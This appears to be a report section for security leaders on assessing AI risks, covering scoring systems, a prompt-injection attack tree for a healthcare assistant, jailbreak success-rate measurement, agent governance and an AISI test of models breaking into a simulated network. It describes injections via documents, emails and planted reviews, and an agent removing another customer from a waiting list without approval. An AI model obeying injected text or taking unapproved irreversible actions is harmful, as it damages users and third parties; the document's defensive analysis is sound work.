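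RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026) gives the clearest comparison of CISOs' concerns with their spending plans. RH-ISAC is an association through which retailers and hospitality companies share threat information, and its report covers more than 200 CISOs. AI is a primary concern for 71% of them, ahead of ransomware and phishing. Nearly 90% expect to spend more on AI-related security, but often by moving money from other parts of the budget.

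RH-ISAC calls the growth in budgets modest, though security spending rose from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue in 2025, an increase of almost a third. For a shop with £20 million in revenue, that would mean £150,000 a year instead of £114,000. The extra £36,000 might pay for some outside testing of the support assistant, but not for another full-time security specialist. If the shop's CISO also wants continuous monitoring, they will probably have to cut something else. Few of the security leaders in BCG's survey planned such cuts. Of the product categories BCG names, firewalls had the largest share of respondents expecting to spend less in 2026 than in 2025, at only 10%.

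## Methods for scoring and comparing AI risks

A CISO who must cut an old protection to pay for a new one has to decide which risk is greater. Security teams can use several methods to quantify that comparison.

| Method | What it rates | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity score | One weakness | A description of the flaw and the system around it | How often attacks happen and what they cost |
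| Attack-defence tree | The routes to a harmful goal in one system | A map of the system and a difficulty rating for each step | How often anyone tries |
| Expected loss | Any mix of deployments | A yearly frequency and a cost for each kind of event | How the attack works |

### Severity scores

The security industry usually rates flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The assessor records how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account or a user's help, and how much damage it does. EchoLeak received two CVSS scores, 9.3 and 7.5, which shows that experts can differ by almost two points on the same flaw.

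OWASP argues that the same flaw is more dangerous in an agent, because the agent can carry an attack further. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) therefore starts with the CVSS score and closes part of the gap between that score and 10:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection. The assessor gives each of the ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker talks to an online assistant over a long period and gradually shifts its goal until the assistant gives inaccurate results.

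| Factor | A full mark means that the agent | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | Has broad and powerful tools | 0 |
| Language | Plans and acts on plain-language instructions | 1 |
| Context | Bases decisions on broad information about its surroundings | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Can respond very differently to the same input | 1 |
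| Opacity | Leaves no trace of why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps its memory between sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or permissions | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works within a complex group of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or write and run code | 1 |

The factors add up to 6.5. The CVSS score is only 2.1, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. Adding the two gives an AIVSS score of 7.1, which counts as High. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the technical flaw.

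The score depends on small judgements. OWASP's scoring guide gives half a mark for self-modification to an agent that can change only its prompts or settings. The assistant in the example changes only its goal, yet OWASP gives it a full mark. With half a mark, the score would be 6.7, which counts as Medium.

The mitigation factor matters even more. An assessor who accepts that protection is strong applies a factor of 0.67, which limits the score to 6.7 and rules out a High or Critical rating for any flaw. OWASP requires evidence that strong protection works under real conditions, but it describes 0.67 as a provisional value that the designers agreed on and still have to test against experience.

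Without mitigation, most agent flaws score near the top of the scale. Three of OWASP's ten examples are Critical on CVSS alone, but with the uplift, seven are Critical and the other three are High. OWASP tells users not to rank flaws within the same band or average scores, because the distance between two scores has no fixed meaning. The same problem weakens the case for the formula, which adds and multiplies such scores.

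### An attack-defence tree for a healthcare assistant

A severity score covers one weakness, but attacks often combine several. An attack-defence tree starts with the attacker's goal and branches into the steps that lead to it. The defender then attaches each control to the steps it makes harder.

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) built three trees for a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. They analysed a design rather than attacking a running system. In this design, a web application passes each question to an orchestrator. The orchestrator plans the work, fetches patient records, calls outside tools such as translators, and prompts the model.

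The researchers drew eight security boundaries through the design. These separate the users, the records platform, outside resources, the orchestrator, exchanges with the model, outside communication, model management and data logs. They treated any data flow across a boundary as a possible attack route. The three attack trees cover attempts to interfere with medical decisions, leak patient records and block access to records. Together they have 15 main branches.

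Nagaraja and Bahsi did not estimate the probability of any step. For each one, they looked for a known software flaw that resembled it and reused the part of the flaw's CVSS score that measures how easy it is to exploit:

exploitability = 8.22 × reach × complexity × privileges × user interaction

The maximum is 3.89, for an easy attack over the internet that needs neither an account nor a user's help. If an attacker has a choice of steps, the branch takes the score of the easiest. If the attacker needs several steps, it takes the score of the hardest. The branch for prompt injection looks like this:

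```
Interfere with medical decisions by prompt injection    3.89
├─ First, control what reaches the model (any one)      3.89
│   ├─ take over a user's account                       2.84
│   ├─ take over a user's computer                      3.89
│   ├─ be a malicious user                              2.84
│   ├─ steal an access key                              2.07
│   └─ intercept the connection                         2.22
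└─ Then, inject a prompt (either one)                   3.89
    ├─ directly                                         3.89
    └─ through a document or tool                       3.89
```

The researchers added 3.60 for the damage and rounded the total up to 7.5. Thirteen of the 15 branches got this score, because most attacks have the maximum exploitability and every goal has the same damage value. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe the score as mainly a tool for ranking and comparison, but it cannot rank the 13 tied branches against each other.

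The tree is more useful for choosing defences because it shows which step limits the attacker. The researchers compared four sets of controls against prompt injection and gave each control a cost level from 1 (very low) to 4 (high).

| Controls added | Easiest way in | Injection step | Final score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Tie sessions to approved devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 6.5 | 3 |
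| Protect all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Filter prompts and separate them from data | 3.89 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect all five ways in and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Tying sessions to approved devices helps only a little, because the attacker can take over an account instead. Human approval makes the injection step harder but does not lower the final score, because getting in is already as hard as the injection step becomes. The researchers still see approval as a useful last safeguard for high-impact actions.

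These results depend heavily on the judgement of Nagaraja and Bahsi, who chose the comparable flaws and decided how much each control would help. For example, they assumed that filtering prompts and marking off outside text would make an easy injection difficult, but Nasr and colleagues broke similar defences more than 95% of the time.

The tree also omits injections sent by outsiders. It assumes that before any injection, even one hidden in a document, the attacker must be a user or take over a user's account, computer, key or connection, but EchoLeak needed only an email. The 5.3 figure therefore overstates the protection for an assistant that reads outsiders' content, because securing the five listed ways in would not stop an injection in a stranger's document.

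The scores do not convert into probabilities. If two independent steps each worked half the time, an attacker would complete both a quarter of the time, but the tree uses only the harder step's score. Monitoring does not change the score, because it limits the damage from an attack without making the attack harder.

A companion paper by the same researchers, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), rates the risks of interference with medical decisions from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplies the two. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness ranks first, at 4 × 5 = 20, followed by corrupted medication advice (16), unauthorised procedures (12) and mix-ups between patients (9). The scores separate the risks better, but the researchers assigned the ratings themselves and left validation by outside experts for later. A likelihood of 4 means that attackers have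 known techniques and the system has moderate protection, and does not correspond to any number of attacks per year.

### Expected yearly loss

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) expresses risk in money. According to the Center for Internet Security's *FAIR*, the analyst estimates how many attacks someone will attempt and what share of them will cause a loss. The cost of a loss includes direct costs, such as the response and lost working time, and later ones, such as fines and damage to the company's reputation. The simplest version of the calculation is:

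expected yearly loss = events per year × cost per event

The following estimates are invented, for a retailer much larger than the kitchen shop. The chatbot's typical mistake is a wrong promise that the retailer has to honour. The email assistant could send customer records to a stranger, and an intruder could find customer data in an employee's personal chatbot account.

| Deployment | Events per year | Cost per event | Expected yearly loss |
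|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot without tools | 12 | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Email assistant that can send data out | 0.2 | $3 million | $600,000 |
| Unapproved employee tools | 0.5 | $400,000 | $200,000 |

A frequency of 0.2 means one event every five years on average. The email assistant has the largest expected loss, although the chatbot causes 60 times as many events. If a control costs $50,000 a year and cuts the email assistant's frequency by 80%, the expected loss falls to $120,000. The control saves $480,000 a year, or $430,000 after its own cost.

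Now suppose the email assistant's true frequency is 0.02, or one event in 50 years. Its expected loss is then only $60,000, the same as the chatbot's, and unapproved tools become the largest risk. The same control would save $48,000 a year, slightly less than it costs.

The CISO can calculate the frequency at which each decision changes. The email assistant is the largest risk if its frequency is above about 0.067 a year, or once in 15 years, because 0.067 × $3 million is about $200,000. The control saves more than it costs if that frequency is above about 0.021 a year, or once in 48 years. Doubling the chatbot's frequency to 24 a year would change neither decision, so there is little point in counting its mistakes more carefully.

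The retailer will not soon be able to determine the email assistant's event frequency from its own records. The chance of five years without an event is about 37% at 0.2 events per year and about 90% at 0.02. Five years without an event would therefore favour the lower frequency without ruling out the higher one, and few companies have run such an assistant for that long.

The CISO can act without knowing which frequency is right. If 0.2 and 0.02 are equally likely, the average frequency is 0.11 and the expected loss is $330,000, so the email assistant still ranks first. It stays first as long as 0.2 has at least about a 26% chance of being right. Even a 1% chance would justify the control, provided the other estimates are correct and the frequency is not well below 0.02.

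Risks with equal expected losses can also be very different. At a frequency of 0.02, the email assistant has the same expected loss as the chatbot, $60,000. The chatbot costs the retailer roughly that amount every year, while the email assistant may cost nothing for decades and then $3 million at once, which could bankrupt a smaller company.

For this reason, the FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, recommends giving results as ranges with probabilities. Analysts often calculate these with a Monte Carlo simulation, which randomly simulates thousands of years. At a frequency of 0.2 events a year, about 82% of the simulated years would have no event, 16% would have one and 2% would have more than one.

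### Why an attack success rate is not a yearly frequency

A CISO might be tempted to use the attack success rate from a test as the frequency. But the rate estimates only one part of it:

events per year = attempts per year × share that succeed × share of successes that cause a loss

Suppose 2% of attempts succeed and every success causes a loss. One attempt a year gives a loss frequency of 0.02 a year, ten attempts give 0.2, and 1,000 attempts give 20. With the same test result, the email assistant's expected annual loss could therefore be $60,000 at one attempt a year or $60 million at 1,000.

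The rate may also count a request as a success if any one of many attempts works. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method could use the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second got only one. If each response had an independent 1% chance of success, the first method would succeed on 98% of requests. An analyst who treated that 98% as the chance per attempt would overestimate losses almost a hundredfold.

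Errors in scoring can distort a low rate just as badly. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate a test will report on average, which depends on how often the judge recognises real successes and how often it mistakes failures for successes. Suppose an attack truly works 0.2% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but also counts 1% of failures as successes:

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 99.8% ≈ 1.2%

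The reported rate is six times the true rate, so an expected loss calculated from it would also be six times too high. This error is less likely when a program checks whether the agent took a particular action than when a model judges the wording of a reply.

### Sorting deployments without frequencies

A company can also prioritize its deployments by their access to sensitive data, their exposure to content that outsiders can write, and their ability to take actions such as sending messages, making payments or deleting data. Meta's Rule of Two uses similar properties, but to limit a single agent rather than to compare deployments.

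| Deployment | Sensitive data | Outsiders' content | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant that can send data out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unapproved employee tools | Yes | Sometimes | Usually not |
| Public chatbot without tools | No | Yes | No |

The email assistant ranks first whether its frequency is 0.2 or 0.02. Someone who knows the systems can fill in this table in an afternoon, and it needs updating only when a system changes. The table also shows possible fixes, because changing any "yes" to "no" contains the damage. Natanzi and Tang support treating power to act as a separate concern, and add "agency control" to the usual security goals. This means that a model cannot exceed its user's intent, its tools' permissions or company policy.

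Sorting is crude, though. Two assistants with three "yes" answers tie, even if one can access ten customer records and the other ten million. The chatbot comes last even if it misstates guarantees to thousands of customers, because the questions do not cover wrong answers. The table also cannot show whether a control is worth $50,000.

### The case for and against numbers

Of these methods, only expected loss lets a CISO compare the price of a control with its benefit. It also makes assumptions easier to challenge. A finance director can dispute a frequency of 0.2, but has little basis for disputing a rating of "high". The FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* similarly argues for replacing subjective questionnaires with data when companies assess AI suppliers.

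The main objection is that there is very little data. Lebo, in *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*, tells analysts to use internal or industry data, but a company with a new email assistant has almost none of its own, and public records miss many attacks. The FAIR Institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk* describes using the strength of the company's controls to estimate what share of attacks succeed, which reintroduces judgement. Lebo works for Safe Security, which sells software for such calculations.

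Experts had similar doubts about ordinary cyberattacks. *Modelling cyber risk*, an older article about banks, quotes Rohan Amin, then CISO at JP Morgan, describing estimates of the loss from a particular event as "at best, a guess". John Elbl of the modelling company Air said that many insurers were naming a price without analysing the risk. If insurers struggled to price well-known kinds of attack, a CISO probably cannot precisely estimate the losses from a new kind of agent.

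A guess can still support a decision if even a large error in the guess wouldn't change the decision. In the retailer's case, a tenfold error in one frequency changes which risk ranks first, but buying the control is still justified unless the CISO is almost certain of the lower figure. A precise-looking $600,000 would hide that difference. The CISO could sort all the deployments first, estimate losses only where an expensive decision depends on them, and show the board the frequency at which that decision would change.

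## How security leaders decide what AI to allow

A CISO with a ranking of risks still has to decide how to answer a sales director who asks for an AI agent. The CISO can block the tool, allow it with limits, supply an approved alternative, judge each request separately, insure against some of the losses, or accept the risk. Most public examples come from organisations that chose to explain their decisions or attracted press attention, so they may not be typical.

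### Blocking a type of product

In December 2025, Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers, which have a built-in assistant that can summarise pages and carry out transactions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's reasons. The assistant could be manipulated through indirect prompt injection, give away a password on a phishing site or make an expensive wrong purchase. Employees could also tell it to complete their security training.

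Infosecurity Magazine reports that the block on AI browsers should last until companies can manage the risks, while Thurrott's *Gartner* quotes advice to block them all "in the foreseeable future". A CISO who follows the advice should decide in advance what evidence would end the block, because the products keep changing. For example, Anthropic's browser agent has since resisted every attack in one test when extra safeguards were on. But an agent that ignores planted instructions can still make its own mistakes, such as ordering 500 toasters instead of 50.

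Blocking an AI tool works best when employees lose little by it. AI browsers are easier to block because employees can still use an ordinary browser and the company controls which programs run on its computers. A block on ChatGPT is harder to enforce because many employees rely on it.

### Judging each product and connection

The US House of Representatives has decided product by product. In June 2023, its administrators allowed staff to use only the paid version of ChatGPT, with privacy settings on and no sensitive data. In March 2024, they banned Microsoft Copilot because it might send House data to cloud services the House had not approved. Axios reported in September 2025 that the House would start offering Copilot to staff with stronger data protections, a difference that a list of approved product names would not show.

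The way a product connects to company data can matter more than the product itself. In April 2025, Patrick Opet, the CISO of the bank JPMorgan Chase, criticised a common type of connection in *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, which is about online software in general. His example is an AI service that organises calendars and connects to a company's email with a "read only" role and an access token. The service cannot change anything, but anyone who breaks into it can read confidential messages. Older designs put several barriers between outside services and internal data, and the token replaces them with a single check.

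Opet wrote that JPMorgan's suppliers had suffered a number of incidents in three years and that the bank had isolated some of those suppliers. The Drift token thefts four months later support his diagnosis.

His remedy is harder to apply. He asks companies to reject such connections unless suppliers offer something better, such as letting customers host the software themselves. A supplier might redesign its product for JPMorgan, but probably not for the kitchen shop. The shop can choose another supplier, narrow the token's permissions or do without the product.

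### Supplying an alternative

JPMorgan restricted employees' use of ChatGPT in February 2023, according to press reports. In 2024, it gave them LLM Suite, an internal portal to outside companies' models. By that August, more than 60,000 employees had access to it, CNBC reported.

That number doesn't show whether employees stopped using unapproved tools. Netskope's records are more encouraging, because most people with a company-managed account seemed to use only that account. A small company can get this benefit without building a portal by buying business accounts for an existing chatbot.

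### Allowing agents with limits

Cyber security agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly published the most detailed official advice on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

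The agencies don't seem to mean this advice literally, since they also describe safeguards for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents only did low-risk work. A literal reading might rule out the kitchen shop's assistant as soon as it reads an order with a home address. The agencies recommend a phased rollout in which the agent gains access and autonomy gradually and loses them after failures. The NCSC's shorter advice, published by New Business, is also to start small and plan for failure.

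The shop could use these stages:

| Stage | What the assistant may do | What the shop checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft replies from the help pages for staff to send | Staff rarely need to correct the facts |
| 2 | Read the order of a logged-in customer and reply directly | Testers cannot make it reveal another customer's order |
| 3 | Propose refunds for staff to approve | Staff understand every proposal they rejected |
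| 4 | Pay refunds of up to £20, with a daily limit on the total | It returns to stage 3 after any unexplained payment |

The agencies say the system's designers or operators must decide which actions need human approval. If the assistant itself assessed whether a refund was risky, a planted review could lead it to classify the refund as routine.

They also warn against checking permissions only at launch. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Nobody notices for some time because the logs show what looks like normal activity by a trusted agent.

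Some tasks do not need an agent. The agencies suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping low-value processes. For example, an ordinary program could refund any broken item under £10. Customers could still lie about the damage, but hidden text could not make the program pay £500.

### Insuring or accepting what remains

Insurance can pay for part of a loss, but insurers disagree about whether to cover AI. In March 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition added wording to confirm that its policies cover security failures caused by AI. Insurers of general liability, which covers injury to other people and damage to their property, have been more cautious. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no plans at that time to use the exclusions.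 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

The kitchen shop might therefore be insured against one failure of its assistant but not another. A cyber policy could cover stolen customer records. If a customer is injured after following wrong advice about rewiring a kettle, the claim would normally fall under general liability insurance, which might exclude it. The shop should describe such cases to its insurer and ask for written confirmation of whether each is covered.

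Insurers also expect companies to describe their security accurately. In 2022, Travelers asked a US court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, International Control Services, had allegedly overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The customer agreed to the cancellation. A company that tells its insurer a person approves every payment could face a similar dispute if it later lets an AI agent make payments without approval.

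Accepting a risk makes sense when the likely losses are small. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 because its website chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had denied responsibility for the chatbot's statements. An airline can afford many errors of that size, but it needs to keep count of them, because a wrong answer given to 10,000 customers could cost millions.

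A company should also record its decision to accept a risk. Otherwise, it may be accepting the risk only because nobody has looked at it. The record could state who accepted the risk, the largest loss they considered and when they will review the decision.

### Moving quickly or waiting

The first argument for fast adoption is that many employees use personal accounts the company cannot see while they wait for an approved tool, a practice known as shadow AI.

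Delay also costs money. Suppose an agent would save the kitchen shop £2,000 a month in staff time. Waiting six months would cost £12,000, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces expected losses by at least that much, for instance by cutting the chance of a £100,000 loss by 12 percentage points.

Someone who favours delay can accept all of this for a chatbot and still object to an agent. A managed chatbot account gives employees a safer way to do what they already do, but an agent can also take actions nobody intended. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. The customer who lost the place had no say in whether the agent was safe enough to use.

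A good rule is to withhold irreversible actions from AI agents and allow the rest, but irreversible actions include more than deletions and payments. Nobody can recall a leaked customer list, so an agent that can only read private records and send email can still do irreversible harm.

Unproven controls are another reason to wait. The agencies warn that current tests of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. But if prompt injection can never be completely ruled out, a company that waits for proof of complete protection will never allow agents. It could instead set an achievable condition, such as limits on payments and recipients that hold even when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

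Human approval is an imperfect alternative, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. Waiting may not settle who is liable, either. A contract can make the supplier repay some of the shop's losses, but a misled customer will probably still claim against the shop, as Air Canada's customer did against the airline.

Security leaders have the most reason to quickly approve AI tools that help employees read and write, such as chatbots, and the most reason to delay agents that act on other people's data or money. A CISO who applies one policy to all AI tools will probably approve chatbots too slowly or agents too quickly.

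### Attackers who use AI

The same security budget has to pay for protection against attackers who use AI, even at a company with no LLM applications. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster, more efficient and able to work on a larger scale, while leaving their goals largely unchanged.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. It reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, without human help, although the network's designers had not planted a way in. The network had separate sections for office work, administration and research. Each model had to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research section's main administrator account.

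*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models tested hypotheses about the defences and built or repaired their own tools.

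Several conditions limit what the result means for a real company.

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards | Public versions may refuse such work |
| Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to alarms | A security team might have noticed within 15 hours |
| A setup error let the models reach internal services from the start | They did not have to break in from outside, though they had no login details |
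| Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, was off | Stealing credentials may have been easier |
| The computers lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Later updates may have closed some routes |
| The network was small, with no cloud login service and no real users | Most companies' networks are very different |
| The goal was one password hash | Stealing data or demanding a ransom takes further steps |

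The attack succeeded in all twelve runs, which shows it was repeatable. But every run targeted the same network, so the result cannot be used to estimate what share of companies the model could break into. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, likewise warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation.

The danger could be greater than the test suggests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI added that the model could do better with a larger budget or a person guiding it.

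Reports of real AI-assisted attacks are rising too. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* states that the NCSC received more of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from greater awareness, and victims cannot always tell whether an attacker used AI. But some Department for Work and Pensions services were still offline a week after an attack that the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, described as "AI-enabled", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

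Haigh's advice to organisations includes taking unnecessary systems off the internet, knowing who owns each connected system, repairing vulnerabilities within hours and practising recovery. He acknowledged that none of this is new. Some of it also protects LLM applications. For example, a list of connected systems helps the kitchen shop find forgotten access tokens, and a tested backup helps it restore records deleted by an intruder or an agent. But testing the support assistant against planted reviews does not stop an intruder elsewhere in the network, so that testing competes with Haigh's measures for money.

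AI can also help defenders. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury have told financial firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can match the speed of attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns CISOs that poorly designed AI defences can open new routes for attackers, for instance by relying on untrusted inputs. A security agent is especially exposed to this because it has to read logs and emails that attackers may have written.

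### Faster patching and the November outages

AI is finding flaws faster than many companies can repair them. Microsoft's security release for November 2026 addressed 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). At ten minutes each, assessing them all would have taken a company about 10 hours in November 2025 and 206 hours in November 2026. Few companies use every affected product, but the increase is still large.

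Installing an update quickly may break a working system, but testing it for longer gives attackers more time. A series of outages in mid-November 2026 drew attention to this problem. The Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault that grounded flights across the US for more than four hours.

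Hurried patching was blamed for only some of this disruption. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said the NSA's classified network had failed to restart properly after patching that followed an alert about PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Microsoft blamed causes including a hidden defect in a network fix, and said AI agents were not responsible. The Transportation Department traced the grounded flights to a router installed during cable replacement, according to Observer. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that an attack had caused them.

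The Observer article is an opinion piece based on its author's work with technology executives, who are not a representative sample. The author also has no inside knowledge of the outages. The article still describes a plausible conflict, in which the same employees have to install security updates, finish projects already promised and launch new AI products. A different manager makes each demand, and often nobody decides which comes first.

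### Who owns the decision

PwC's survey found no agreement about who is accountable for AI, and the CISO was not the most common answer. Each of the usual candidates knows something the others don't and has an incentive that could bias their decision.

| Role | What they can judge best | Why they should not decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| CISO | How an attacker could misuse the tool | Takes the blame for breaches but not for lost savings |
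| Technology chief | Whether staff can run, update and switch off the tool | Has other projects to deliver with the same staff |
| AI chief | Which departments need the tool and which model suits them | May be judged by how many people use AI |
| Board | How large a loss the company can bear | Depends on what the other three report |

In one workable arrangement, the manager who wants the tool owns its risk, and the CISO sets security conditions and has the authority to disconnect it. The board decides only cases where the potential loss exceeds an agreed amount. The technology chief needs a say in the timing, because a tool that nobody has time to maintain will become less secure. The agencies' guidance tells companies to define risk ownership and legal accountability in their policies, but it does not prescribe this division.

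CISOs also have a personal reason to want the business owner's signature. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its CISO over statements about the company's security. It dropped the case in November 2025, after the CISO had been a defendant for two years.

EU law limits how much a board can delegate. The NIS2 directive requires the management of organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to approve and oversee cyber security measures, and member states must make it possible to hold managers liable for failures. The Digital Operational Resilience Act gives the management of banks and insurers ultimate responsibility for technology risk, and neither law exempts a system because it uses AI.

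The UK is also planning stricter rules. ITPro reports that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. To meet that deadline, a company needs someone with the authority to declare an incident at night or at the weekend, including when the first sign is an AI agent behaving strangely.
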